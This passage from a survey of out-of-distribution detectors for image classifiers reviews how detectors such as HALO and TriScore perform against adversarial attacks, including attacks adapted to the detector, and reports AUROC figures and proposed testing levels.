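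Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing: strong standard attacks, realistic datasets and varied networks, an explicit strategy for countering attacks, and attacks adapted to the detector. They want every new OOD detector to go through at least the first level, but do not consider the last one the ultimate goal. But the last level is the relevant one for a system that faces real attackers.

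### Newer detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector can still fail on altered inputs when its classifier has been trained to withstand them. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with points on a plane, where two regions contain known classes and two contain outliers. A network could classify and detect perfectly in this example even when points are altered, but training only its classification to withstand alterations is not enough to achieve this. The paper argues that the network must also train on altered outliers.

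In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested 15 existing post-hoc detectors and a new one on four ImageNet classifiers, using ten attacks on the classifiers. The new detector combines an energy score, an estimate of how easily the answer would change, and a measure of how stable the predictions are when the image is flipped or cropped. It had the best average AUROC on all four classifiers, but these averages were only 0.62 to 0.72. To catch 95% of the altered images, it would have to reject 71% to 89% of ordinary ones.

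Detectors that did well on ordinary OOD images did worse on altered ones. ViM, KNN and CADRef, which all use the network's features, had AUROCs 26 to 28 points lower on the altered images. The new detector's AUROC was 17 points lower, but seven of the existing detectors did better than it on ordinary OOD images.

Gursoy and Mansard also tried attacks that took their detector into account, and report that it is not robust to them. Many of the resulting images also evaded softmax, energy and other existing scores, which the attacks had not targeted. Switching to another standard score after an attack may therefore give little protection.
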